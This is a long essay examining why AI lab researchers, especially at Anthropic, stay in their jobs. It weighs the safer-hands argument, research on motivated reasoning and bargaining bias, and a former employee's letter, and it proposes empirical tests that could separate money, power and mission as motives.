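In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says he isn't sure whether someone may build a technology that threatens everyone's life because they would do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who does so also has "an even greater responsibility" to do everything they can to "change the circumstances".

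The safer-hands argument implies that someone who builds a dangerous technology only because a race forces them to should badly want the race to end. If a firefighter says they had to drive through a crowd because the road was blocked, people will expect them to help clear the road. A lab that treats the race as something no one can change has given a reason for taking part but has not met the responsibility that comes with it.

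Soares thinks Anthropic's leaders fall short of this standard, partly because they don't speak plainly enough. He cites a September 2026 interview in which the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon had not been primarily worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Vague answers give voters and politicians less reason to support a binding slowdown, even if the speaker wants one.

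Amodei could reply that he publicly called for a slowdown that same month. That was an attempt to change the circumstances, so he and Soares disagree partly about how much effort is enough. "Everything in your power" is a very demanding standard, and a company could always do more. But even a less strict duty would rule out lobbying against reasonable limits or playing down the danger to protect sales.

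The duty should also depend on a person's influence. A chief executive can warn governments about the danger and offer to accept outside inspection. An engineer can sign a public letter, support colleagues who raise concerns or refuse a particular task. None of this requires quitting, so an engineer can't dismiss it by saying that a substitute would do the same job.

### How long a lead would last

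*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues against a more specific plan. CA23, who posts on the online forum LessWrong, infers from Anthropic's behavior that the company intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause to spend its lead on alignment research. After that, it would let AI improve itself rapidly and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence. Anthropic might not describe its strategy this way.

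CA23 argues that the strategy is deeply flawed but gives several arguments for it. Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Few other groups have a fully worked-out plan for making humanity safe from extinction. CA23 also says the strategy might be the best one available if there is almost no risk of AI having the wrong aims. That last argument gives little support to a researcher like Hubinger, who stays at Anthropic because he considers the risk serious.

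CA23's first objection is that Anthropic probably won't have much of a lead to use for a pause, perhaps less than a month. If alignment needs two more years of research, a one-month pause provides about 4% of that time. Anthropic may also have had to hasten the danger to gain that lead. If keeping pace with Anthropic led its rivals to reach the same level six months earlier, a one-month pause would recover only one of those months.

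The result also fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. A leader that knows its rival is close behind has a strong incentive to cut precautions, however careful it meant to be. The plan could still work if AI systems did years of alignment research in a few weeks, or if the other labs agreed to pause at the same time. But relying on AI systems for the research requires people to trust the work of the same systems they are trying to make safe, and a joint pause would achieve much of what labs could achieve by slowing down without racing first.

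### Safety jobs and capabilities jobs

These arguments are stronger for safety researchers than for capabilities researchers. In the earlier example, the risk is 15% if the careful lab wins and 25% if its rival does. If both labs adopt a safety technique that lowers each figure by one percentage point, the overall risk falls by one point. An advance in capabilities that raises the careful lab's chance of winning by one point lowers the overall risk by only a tenth of a point, and even that benefit may disappear if the advance also speeds up the race.

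The comparison is less favorable to safety research that helps a lab build more capable models. Carlsmith thinks parts of the safety community have worried too much about this side effect, though he sees arguments on both sides. A safety researcher can reduce the problem by choosing projects that make models easier to inspect or control without making them much more capable, and by publishing the results so other labs can use them.

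A capabilities researcher's unselfish case for staying depends more on influence. Someone senior might persuade the company to delay a dangerous training run, or might decide whether to start it. Someone who prepares training data seldom has that authority. Their best unselfish argument is that their company is much safer than its rivals and that their work helps it win. This requires a lot of trust in the people who run the company. They could often serve the same goal more directly by moving to a safety team.

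Even a safety researcher may be more useful elsewhere. Benton had the access and colleagues that Carlsmith valued, but he doubts that the political will for restraint will develop while nobody outside the companies can see their most advanced systems. An AI could start improving itself rapidly, or escape its developers' control, without anyone outside the company knowing. Part of his work at METR will be to change that, and he wants to show that independent checks on the companies are possible.

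## How self-interest can shape what researchers believe

A researcher can sincerely believe the safer-hands argument partly because it lets them keep a job they enjoy. When they weigh staying against leaving, the arguments for staying seem stronger than they would if their job didn't depend on the conclusion. This can happen without the researcher deciding that money matters more than other people's lives.

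Self-interest works indirectly here, by influencing which reasons for staying in the job a researcher finds convincing. The researcher would give those reasons, such as careless rivals or useful safety work, in a private diary as readily as to a reporter, so evidence of sincerity doesn't count against this explanation. The interest doesn't have to be financial. Someone may want to stay near their friends, or to keep believing that they have spent the past five years well.

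### The steps of motivated reasoning

The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished two goals that people can have when they think about a question. One is to find the right answer, whatever it is, and the other is to reach a particular answer. People with the second goal can't simply believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. At an AI lab, the steps might go like this:

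1. A researcher wants it to be true that their company is more careful than its rivals, and asks themselves whether it is.
2. They search their memory. The company's published safety research comes to mind, along with a rival's worst scandal.
3. They combine these facts into an argument that seems good enough to convince an outsider.
4. They accept the conclusion and feel that they have been objective, because they did consider evidence.

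Much of the distortion can happen while people look for evidence, because they tend to look for facts that fit the idea they are testing, even if they don't care about the answer. Kunda describes an experiment in which participants read about someone's behavior and judged several days later whether that person suited a job. They recalled more facts that made the person seem outgoing when the job called for an extrovert, and more that made the person seem introverted when it called for an introvert. A researcher who asked whether a rival might be just as careful as their own lab could recall different facts, but one who wants to stay at the lab has little reason to ask.

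People's wishes can also affect how they judge new evidence. In one of Kunda's studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no difference, and neither did women when the article described the health risks as minor. The women seem to have doubted the article because they had something to lose if it was true. If heavy consumers had doubted it because they knew more about caffeine or trusted it more from the start, the men should have shown the same pattern.

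The bias has limits. In a related study, readers with something to lose rated a study's methods as less sound than other readers did, but they still recognized which parts were stronger. Kunda also argues that people can study an argument closely and still be biased. A researcher who has read a lot about AI risk may therefore be no less prone to this error than a colleague who has read little, and has more material for building a justification.

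Because of these limits, self-interest probably distorts beliefs most when they are hard to check. Someone who regularly sees models misbehave in tests will find it hard to believe that AI is harmless. But nobody can check how a rival would have handled superintelligence or how much one more competitor speeds up the race, so a researcher can much more easily be hopeful about those questions. Small errors on several of them can reverse a decision. The table illustrates this by using invented numbers in the earlier calculation of whether a careful lab lowers the danger by taking part.

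| | Neutral estimate | Slightly hopeful estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the careful lab wins | 30% | 35% |
| Risk of catastrophe if a rival wins | 25% | 27% |
| Risk of catastrophe if the careful lab wins | 15% | 14% |
| Risk added by the careful lab's participation | 4 points | 3.5 points |
| Overall effect of taking part | Risk rises by 1 point | Risk falls by about 1 point |

Each change in the table is small enough to look reasonable, and a colleague who questioned one would probably lose the argument. Together, the changes shift the conclusion from closing the lab to keeping it open.

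Kunda considers the evidence that wishes affect reasoning quite strong, but says the case for her proposed mechanism, a biased memory search, is "by no means ironclad", because nobody can observe such a search directly.

### Akerlof and Dickens on dangerous jobs

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens built a model based on the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions clash with their beliefs. In the model, workers accept a hazardous job because it pays more, persuade themselves that it isn't hazardous, and so don't buy safety equipment when they could, according to *Cognitive Dissonance Explains Certain Economic Behaviors*, a summary from the Foundation for Economic Education.

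In Akerlof and Dickens's model, people partly choose their beliefs by weighing the comfort of a belief against the mistakes it will lead them to make. Suppose a factory worker would suffer $300 worth of fear during the first year if they admitted that a machine was dangerous. In the second year, a $100 safety guard comes on the market that would prevent $500 worth of expected injuries. A worker who has decided that the machine is safe avoids the fear but won't buy the guard, and so misses a net benefit of $400, which is more than the $300 saved. If the guard would prevent only $250 worth of injuries, the worker misses a net benefit of only $150 and is better off believing that the machine is safe. Akerlof and Dickens argued that safety laws can therefore help workers, because a law that requires the guard protects people who no longer believe they need it.

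Studies of real workers count against the strongest version of the theory. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) cite earlier research by Viscusi in which workers' perceptions of danger rose with the actual risk in their industry. A 1991 article from the Cato Institute says that workers learn about the risks on the job and that many then quit. But neither finding rules out partial denial. If every worker estimated the risk at half its true level, workers in dangerous industries would still report more danger than those in safe ones.

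Resignations also make denial harder to detect. If the researchers most troubled by the danger leave a lab, the remaining staff will seem more comfortable with it, even if nobody has changed their mind.

### Why a comforting belief costs an AI researcher so little

Factory workers who wrongly believe that a machine is safe may lose a hand, so they have a strong reason to see the danger clearly. An AI researcher has much less reason to avoid the same kind of mistake. In the earlier example, a researcher's own expected loss from adding to the risk was only $10, so a comforting belief that keeps them in the job leaves them better off if it is worth more than that to them.

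AI researchers also get little feedback on whether their beliefs about the danger are right. Factory workers can check their beliefs about the machines against each year's accident record, but AI labs have no past extinctions to learn from. One researcher's denial can also encourage another's, because if everyone else will keep building anyway, a researcher who faces the danger becomes frightened of the future but has very little power to change it.

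A founder loses more from a mistaken belief, but even the $100,000 in the earlier example is small compared with the fortune, life's work and reputation they might lose by deciding that the company should not exist.

Because being wrong does an individual little harm, people can hold even an alarming belief if their colleagues respect them for it. At Anthropic, concern about extinction has been respectable from the start, while the idea that the company makes extinction more likely is much less welcome. Motivated reasoning could therefore leave its staff willing to say that AI may kill everyone but too generous in judging their own part in it.

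Kunda's review helps explain why the second belief would be hard to accept. In the experiments she describes, people changed their attitudes to justify an action mainly when they had chosen it freely and could have foreseen the harm. Many frontier lab researchers fit that description, since they had other job offers and had read the warnings. The effect disappeared when people could reassure themselves in an unrelated way that they weren't fools. A researcher whose self-respect depends heavily on doing good through AI may therefore find it harder to admit that the work is harmful than one who also takes pride in something else.

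### The bargaining experiments

People at AI labs chose their employers, so their trust in a company could be a cause or a result of working there. Experimenters can separate the two by assigning people to sides at random. In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues did this in experiments about a lawsuit over a road accident.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), a set of lecture notes, describes the design. One participant played an injured motorcyclist who was suing for $100,000, and another played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had read them. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never agreed, the driver had to pay $30,560, the amount a judge had awarded after reading the same material.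 The participants didn't know that figure. They played for real money, but only $1 for every $10,000 in the case.

Before bargaining, each participant estimated what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and guessed the judge's award. Participants earned an extra dollar if their guess was within $5,000 of the award, so they had a reason to be accurate. In an early version of the experiment, published in 1993, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged $14,527 higher than the drivers', according to McAdams's (1998) review of experiments on law and economics. The two sides' estimates of a fair settlement differed by $17,709.

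That result didn't prove that biased judgments prevented agreement, because stubbornness could make people both optimistic about their case and unwilling to compromise. So in 1995 the experimenters varied when participants learned their role. When participants learned it before reading the testimony, 72% of pairs settled, compared with 94% when they learned it after reading the testimony and writing down their estimates. The two sides' estimates differed only when they had known their roles while reading. It seems to be easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change a fair judgment after making it.

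Later experiments tested whether people could correct the bias. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran the lawsuit experiment with 49 pairs of business students, all of whom knew their roles before reading. Of the pairs who bargained as usual, 35% failed to settle, compared with 4% of those who first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Listing weaknesses also cut the average gap between the two sides' guesses from $21,783 to $4,676. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

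The bias can appear quickly. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) studied 391 law students who argued a real insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court as a classroom exercise. Within 40 minutes of learning their role, more than half of those representing the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those on the other side. Students who had known their role for five days were no more biased. Reminding students to answer as neutral observers did not reduce the bias.

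Spamann doubts that "motivated reasoning" is the right name for this effect, because such biases persist after people give up the role and no longer have any reason to favor a side. They may just prefer a coherent story. If so, even an AI researcher with no company shares and little ambition could absorb the company's view by spending all day working on its side of the question.

Spamann notes that *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) replicated the original result. But students bargaining for a few dollars are very different from researchers who have thought about AI for years. The students also had only half an hour and no outside critics, while lab staff can read objections to their employer every day.

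The experiments suggest that views people form before they have a stake in the outcome should be fairly resistant to later interests. Many early Anthropic employees came from the AI safety community, so they had formed their view of the danger before they had a stake in any company. But they would have formed many of their opinions about Anthropic's strategy and its competitors after joining, when their stake in the company could influence what they concluded.

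When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he did something roughly similar to the weakness-listing exercise. He published the main objections to his decision, including the possibility that his shares would bias him. But he also answered most of the objections, whereas the business students only had to list their weaknesses.

### Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues

Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, says this kind of reasoning affected him. He joined the company in October 2024, worked on training its models to use computers, and later led a team that built internal research tools. He quit around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. After hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, he published his conclusions on November 26 in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*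 (Zarkesh, 2026), which describes how good intentions could lead the company's staff astray.

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's founders sincerely believed that the people developing AGI should understand its risks and be willing to make sacrifices to avoid them. He also thinks the company selects for altruistic people, and is confident that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he thinks the founders' belief leads to trouble because, if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks unselfish, and compromising on safety to do so becomes easier to justify. He gradually became disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

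Zarkesh sees this in how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company wasn't sure it should do capabilities research. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Eventually it came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. He thinks competition also weakened its safety policies. His examples include the removal of its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions and its decision, later reversed, to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it doesn't store certain customers' data.

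Zarkesh also credits the company with setting an example for other companies on safety and openness, producing useful alignment research, helping politicians work on regulation and doing a great deal to warn people about the risks. More recently, it made what he considers real sacrifices without waiting for its rivals. It let outside evaluators work inside the company, delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work.

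He still finds it hard to justify Anthropic's overall effect on the world. He thinks it sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. It also helped China catch up, because developers there could train their models on the output of Anthropic's models. He is even more worried by what he calls its "dogmatic and hawkish" views of competitors and China, which he believes have made cooperation harder.

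Zarkesh connects these two complaints. Anthropic justifies much of its speed by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals, especially Altman and OpenAI. If its staff came to trust OpenAI more, they would find it harder to defend their own pace on safety grounds. Even slight distrust can be enough to justify racing, since the founder in the earlier calculation would race even if the rival's world would be 80% as good as their own.

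The incentive also affects individuals. Zarkesh writes that people who see themselves as altruists find it "extraordinarily uncomfortable" to consider that their work may do harm. He had been proud of his own work, and the possibility that it was harmful became harder to dismiss as he saw other labs come to share many of Anthropic's concerns. He began to question the company while he was there, but says he didn't see the full extent of his motivated reasoning until he left.

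Zarkesh is most concerned about how the labs will agree to slow down. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well a model predicts text that labs usually keep private. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would do the same. He admits that OpenAI may favor a limit based on this measure because it would suit its position, and that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. But every limit has reasonable arguments against it, and he fears that even Anthropic may not be able to tell its honest objections from those motivated by competition.

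Negotiations of this kind resemble the bargaining experiments. Each lab knows its side before it examines the proposals, and each may sincerely believe that the limit that suits it is fair. If the comparison holds, goodwill and warnings about bias won't be enough to produce an agreement. Requiring each lab to write down the weaknesses of its own proposal before the talks begin might help more.

Some facts fit Zarkesh's account poorly. Anthropic's founders already distrusted OpenAI's leaders when they left to start the company, so they didn't invent that distrust to defend an existing business. Later events gave other people grounds for it, including OpenAI's exit agreements and the former directors' complaints about Altman. The sacrifices Zarkesh lists also show that Anthropic's staff can sometimes recognize a reason to fall behind and act on it. He makes a more convincing case that their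 judgment is under constant pressure than that it is wrong.

### The same charge against safety advocates

Critics of the labs have interests too. A nonprofit that works to prevent extinction depends on donors who think extinction is likely. A safety researcher's work would matter less if AI turned out to be easy to control, and a writer who has predicted disaster for ten years would be embarrassed to take that back. Any of them could search their memory for alarming evidence as selectively as a lab employee searches for reassurance.

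Advocates usually have much less money at stake than lab staff, but they may still be biased. The business students and law students became biased over small rewards or none, so a modest salary and the respect of one's friends could easily be enough. Mistakes on the side of alarm can also harm other people. If superintelligence would cure diseases and the danger is small, people will die during an unnecessary delay.

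The charge of self-interest is also too easy to make. A critic can blame lab employees' shares when they play down the danger, and can say they want their product to sound powerful when they stress it. An explanation that fits every belief can't show why someone holds a particular one. Zarkesh's version is more useful because it is specific enough to test. It implies that lab staff will judge their rivals more harshly than equally informed people with nothing at stake would, and researchers could test this by surveying people before and after they join a lab.

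### Motives and arguments

Showing that someone has a motive to believe a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. The motorcyclists in the experiments wanted a large award, and the judge could still have given them one. Spamann points out that when two randomly assigned groups make different predictions, at least one group must be biased, but we can't tell which from the difference alone. Likewise, an outsider can't tell who is right about Anthropic just because its staff and their critics disagree.

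A researcher's self-interest should matter more when people have to take the researcher's word for a claim. If a researcher publishes a method for detecting deception in AI models, others can test it, so the researcher's shares in their company hardly matter. Outsiders have to rely much more on the researcher's judgment when the claim is that their company would handle superintelligence better than OpenAI would. The case for staying at a frontier lab depends heavily on claims like this.

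Former employees have biases of their own. Kunda cites studies in which people remembered doing something more often when it fitted the attitudes they currently wanted to hold. Someone who has given up a valuable job will want to believe they had good reason to, and may remember their old doubts as stronger and their colleagues as more closed-minded than they were. Many of Zarkesh's later conversations were with employees of rival labs, who had reasons to make their own companies look good.

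His admission of bias is stronger evidence than his criticism of others, because it reflects badly on him and he knows his own mind better than theirs. But he presumably felt objective while he worked at Anthropic, as he does now. If Kunda is right that people can't see this bias while it is affecting them, he can't use that feeling to judge which of his two views is more accurate.

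## What evidence would separate the explanations

Asking researchers why they stay won't settle which explanation is right, because people often can't detect motivated reasoning in themselves. Investigators also have to look at what researchers do. A choice favors one explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under the others, and many choices that seem revealing don't meet this standard.

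### Why staying reveals so little

Suppose, using invented percentages, that 1% of the researchers who are at a lab for the money would quit before their shares vest, compared with 5% of those who are there to make AI safer. Someone who began by thinking the two motives equally likely should be 83% confident that a researcher who gives up unvested shares, as Mills reported that Coxon did, was there to make AI safer. If the researcher stays instead, the same person should be only 51% confident that the motive is money.

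How common each motive is also matters. If a lab has 800 money-driven researchers and 200 mission-driven ones, and 1% of the first group and 5% of the second quit early, then 8 money-driven and 10 mission-driven researchers would give up their shares. Almost half of those who quit would have been there for the money, and might have left because of a better offer or an illness in the family.

Staying for years adds little evidence that money is the reason a researcher stays. A four-year grant that vests every three months has 16 vesting dates. Even if the same percentages applied anew before each date, staying for all 16 would favor the money explanation by slightly less than 2 to 1.

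The calculation also assumes that the mission gives people a reason to leave. A safety researcher who thinks the job lowers the danger has no more reason to quit than a colleague who is there for the money. If 1% of each group would quit early, a resignation would not be evidence of motive.

Large groups are more informative than individuals. Among 1,000 researchers, 10 early resignations would be easy to distinguish from 50. But nobody knows the real percentages, so investigators need cases where one explanation predicts a difference between two groups or two dates and another doesn't.

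### What each explanation predicts

The table gives rough predictions for a capabilities researcher at a frontier lab.

| Main reason for staying | Quits soon after shares vest? | Backs a binding slowdown that cuts their own wealth? | Would help a careful rival win? | Would move to safety research at equal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the danger | No more than other workers | No | No | No |
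| Hopes for a much longer life | No | Depends on age and health | Yes, if the rival is as fast | No strong reason to |
| Money | Yes | No | No | Yes, if even slightly worried |
| Power | No | Only if it protects their own lead | No | Only if they keep their influence |
| Curiosity and career | No | Possibly, since everyone would have to wait | Yes, if they can take part | Not if they most enjoy building models |
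| Safer hands | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Self-interest that bends belief | No clear pattern | In principle, but finds fault with actual proposals | In principle, but thinks no rival is careful enough | Seldom, because the current job already seems to help |

Investigators need several tests because the same behavior can have different motives. A researcher who won't help a rival, for example, may want money or power, or may see no danger in the technology. Some of the tests should follow the same people's beliefs over time.

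### Departures after vesting

The money explanation predicts that resignations will jump after vesting, and economists have found such a jump, though at ordinary companies. Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, studied employees with stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price. The quitting rate rose by 88% to 239% shortly after the options vested, and it rose more for people whose options were worth more. The vesting dates were partly random, so the jump probably wasn't caused by something else that happened at the same time.

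Vesting can have a large effect on whether leaders stay, too. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (2018) examines 723 firms that suddenly dropped their vesting periods after a change in regulation. Their chief executives could then keep 33% more of their options if they left, and the rate of voluntary departures rose from 5% to 21%.

A similar jump in departures at an AI lab would favor money over curiosity, power and the safer-hands argument, because none of those gives anyone a reason to leave in a particular month. But people resigning on principle may also time their exit around vesting, and Gong and colleagues estimate that options delayed departures by only three to five months. Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018) found in *The Option to Quit* that fewer people left during the three years after a large grant, but extra departures in the fourth year offset 87% of the reduction.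 Vesting seems to affect when people leave much more than whether they do.

Employees who are not worried about AI also wait for their shares before leaving, so a jump in departures across the whole workforce after they receive them would show only that lab staff resemble other workers. A better test would compare unworried employees with colleagues who had privately reported a high p(doom). If departures jumped more among the worried staff, money had probably been holding back people who wanted to leave. Investigators would also have to check where people went, because someone who moves to another frontier lab has not left dangerous work.

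If money is what keeps AI researchers at their companies, more of them should leave after a steep fall in the share price. Aldatmaz and colleagues found that grants reduced departures only when the stock market had done well since the grant, presumably because staff otherwise had little to lose by leaving. But a fall in the share price can also mean that the company is in trouble, which would give people other reasons to go.

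The end of a lock-up tests something slightly different, because a lock-up never gave staff who cared only about money a reason to stay. If many employees resigned when it ended, that would suggest that some had wanted to leave earlier but couldn't afford to until they could sell their shares. This will be hard to see at Anthropic because, as MarketWatch reports, its lock-up ends in many steps over about a year. Investigators would need to know when each person could first sell enough shares to feel secure.

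### Luck in the size of a fortune

Two engineers who do the same job can end up with very different fortunes because one joined just before the share price jumped. Suppose each receives a stock grant worth $1 million, one when the shares cost $10 and the other three months later, when they cost $40. If the price reaches $80, the earlier recruit has $8 million and the later one has $2 million.

Comparing engineers who by luck own more of their company's shares with those who own fewer would separate motivated reasoning from self-selection, the tendency of people with certain views to choose certain employers. If owning more shares changes what people believe, the engineers with more should on average think better of the company and worse of proposals to slow it down. If people instead join labs they already agree with, both groups should hold similar views.

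Experiments have shown that small investments can change people's opinions. Before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (2016), in *Valuing Peace*, gave a random subset of 1,345 Jewish voters about $50 or $100 to invest and gave the rest nothing. Among those who received nothing, 25% voted for parties that supported peace talks, and the share was 4 to 6 percentage points higher among the investors. The effect was at least as large among investors who no longer held any investments on election day, so they weren't just voting to raise the value of their shares. A later experiment, described in Naked Capitalism's *How financial markets shape social values and political views* (2021), found that investing moved people's social and economic values to the right by 9% to 12% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters.

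The Israeli experiment also shows how the test could fail at a lab. An investment of $50 changed people's views almost as much as one of $100. If the same is true of larger sums, $2 million and $8 million could have equal effects, and a comparison of the two engineers would find no difference even though both were biased. Investigators would need a third group with no shares.

A difference between the groups could come from knowledge rather than bias. Jha and Shayo found that investors learned more about financial markets and came to expect greater economic benefits from peace. Lab employees with more shares may likewise follow their company more closely and learn things that are true.

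A windfall can also make people grateful. *Stock Option Exercise and Gift Exchange Relationships* (Cappelli and Conyon, 2011) found that employees at a large American company did better work after making larger profits on their options. It treated the differences in profit as largely a matter of luck. An AI researcher who had a similar windfall might defend their lab out of loyalty, without caring about the future share price.

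The test works best when it compares people hired within a few months of each other, because someone who joined Anthropic in 2021 differs from a 2026 recruit in much more than wealth, including their views on AI safety when they applied.

### Selling shares and giving them away

Finance researchers have used people's private investments to find out what those people really believed. After the American housing crash, many people suspected that the bankers who turned mortgages into securities had known it was coming. To test this, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, took these bankers' names from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and looked up each person's own property deals in public records.

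If the bankers had expected a crash, they should have sold their homes, or at least not bought second ones, but they bought more property during the boom. Their homes also did worse as investments than those of financial analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and lawyers who didn't specialize in real estate. Cheng and colleagues concluded that bad incentives alone couldn't explain the crisis, because many of the bankers seem to have sincerely misjudged the market. However, the researchers couldn't see everything the bankers owned, so some bankers may have protected themselves in other ways.

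A similar test could separate AI researchers who doubt the danger from those who believe in it and work anyway, but it would be much weaker. A banker who foresaw the crash could save money by selling a house, whereas a researcher who foresees extinction gains nothing by selling shares, because the cash would be worthless too. A 10% chance of extinction also leaves a 90% chance of needing a pension, so a researcher who keeps all their shares and saves for retirement may still fully believe Hubinger's estimate.

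People with most of their wealth in one company have good reason to sell some of their shares, whatever they think of AI. According to Reuters, Anthropic was considering in July 2026 whether to make all its staff sell on preset schedules. Under such a rule, the timing of a sale would not be evidence of what the seller had just learned.

Giving shares away is better evidence against personal greed, because the donor usually ends up poorer. But tax relief and matching gifts from an employer can make a donation much cheaper than it looks, and someone who gives away 80% of $40 million still has $8 million. A donor who has pledged shares to charity but not yet given them still wants the price to rise, so the pledge doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Irrevocably giving the shares to a charity that sells them at once would remove more of it.

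### Beliefs before, during and after the job

If motivated reasoning is the explanation, people's views should move toward their employer's after they join. Someone who accepted the safer-hands argument before joining shouldn't need to change their mind. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, measured this kind of shift at international debating competitions, where the organizers assign sides at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters were more likely to believe factual claims that helped their own side. Hearing the opposing arguments for an hour did little to close the gap between the sides' beliefs.

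Schwardmann and colleagues paid debaters for accuracy, using a rule that rewards honesty. If a debater gave a claim a probability *r*, their chance of winning a prize was:

1 − (*R* − *r*)²

Here *R* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely has a 79% chance of winning the prize if they report 70%, but only 75% if they report 90%. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 didn't noticeably reduce the bias in factual beliefs, which suggests the debaters meant what they said.

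Investigators could pay lab staff for accurate forecasts of events that investigators can check within a year, such as whether an outside assessor will find a serious fault in the staff's own lab's safeguards or in a rival's. They would use near-term events because nobody could collect a payment for correctly predicting extinction. They could also put the same questions to applicants before any lab hires them, and ask again every six months afterward.

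New employees learn from unreleased models and internal tests, so a change in their beliefs isn't necessarily due to bias. Comparing several labs would help tell learning from bias. If recruits at Anthropic and OpenAI each come to think their own lab is the safest, at least one group must be wrong.

Surveys of people who have left are harder to interpret. In Jha and Shayo's experiment, the effects on political views were still visible a year later. A former employee who still trusts the company may have judged it correctly or may have kept an old bias. Someone who turns against the company may likewise have judged it correctly or may be biased against it.

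### Support for a slowdown that costs money

Researchers who race only because their rivals do should support a binding slowdown even if it would halve the value of their shares, while those who stay for the money should oppose it. Support for such a rule is therefore much better evidence for distinguishing the two motives than a decision to stay, which both would predict.

The exception is a slowdown that protects the company's lead. Suppose a limit on training cuts the industry's total profits by 20% but makes it so hard to catch up that the leader's share of those profits rises from 40% to 55%. The leader's profits would then rise by 10%, and its shareholders could support the rule purely out of self-interest. Investigators should therefore ask about several possible rules, including some that would clearly cost the leader money.

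Opposition to a limit on AI research can also mislead. An employee may fear that a government would abuse its power to enforce the limit, or that China would ignore it. Someone with a serious illness may not want to wait for a cure.

Signing an open letter is weak evidence because signers usually risk very little. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the July letter "Pacing the Frontier" sought tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it called for preparation, not a change of pace now. An employee motivated by money could sign it without expecting to lose anything.

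A more revealing test would be to ask capabilities researchers to promise to stop training stronger models once 80% of their counterparts at every frontier lab had promised the same. Those who are racing only because others are should be willing to sign, while those who would lose a fortune by stopping should hesitate. The test works only if the researchers think 80% is within reach, since otherwise they could sign without expecting to have to stop.

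### Helping a careful rival win

A founder who wants power and a founder who cares only about safety will both race against a reckless competitor, but they should behave differently toward a careful one. If a rival would handle superintelligence just as safely as they would, only the founder who wants power has a reason to mind losing.

It is hard to agree on which labs count as careful. Motivated reasoning would lead staff, including founders, to find fault with every competitor, and they might sincerely say they would help a careful rival if one existed. Investigators could first ask them what a careful lab would do, then have outsiders score all the labs against their answers. If a rival scored higher by a founder's own standards and the founder still refused to help it, the argument that the technology is safer in the founder's hands would look much less like the real reason for building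 it.

The kind of help a lab offers also matters. A lab that publishes a safety technique gives up little competitive advantage and improves its reputation. Sharing a method for training stronger models gives up much more, but it could also speed up the race, so a careful person might refuse. The clearest evidence would be a leader who could have kept customers or authority but gave them up to a safer competitor.

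### Moving to safety research at equal pay

A lab could test whether money or curiosity keeps a capabilities researcher in their job by offering them a safety job with the same salary and shares. If only money kept them there, even a slight worry about AI should make them accept. A researcher who most enjoys building larger models should still decline.

Researchers may refuse to move to a safety team even for equal pay. Some may expect fewer promotions or less computing power there. Others may refuse for unselfish reasons, because they think helping the most careful lab win matters more. Researchers who aren't worried about the technology have no reason to move at any ordinary salary.

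People who take jobs building AI they consider dangerous may not be doing so to reduce the danger. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, ran an experiment in which some jobs required participants to make a dishonest statement and reduce a donation to a good cause. The number of jobs was fixed, so refusing one only passed it to someone else. Workers could also give up some of their own earnings to reduce the harm. People who cared only about results should have wanted these jobs as much as similar jobs that did good. Instead, those who cared most about acting morally were less willing to take them.

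This resembles the situation of a researcher who believes someone else would do the same work. It suggests that many people avoid a job they consider wrong even when refusing does no good. Researchers who move to safety research may also be trying to avoid taking part in work they consider wrong.

### Obstacles common to every test

Most people have more than one motive, and the effect of one can depend on the others. Suppose pay and the mission each add 5 points to a job's appeal, and a researcher will leave if the total falls below 8. Removing either would make the researcher leave, so one study could correctly conclude that pay keeps the researcher at the lab, and another that the mission does.

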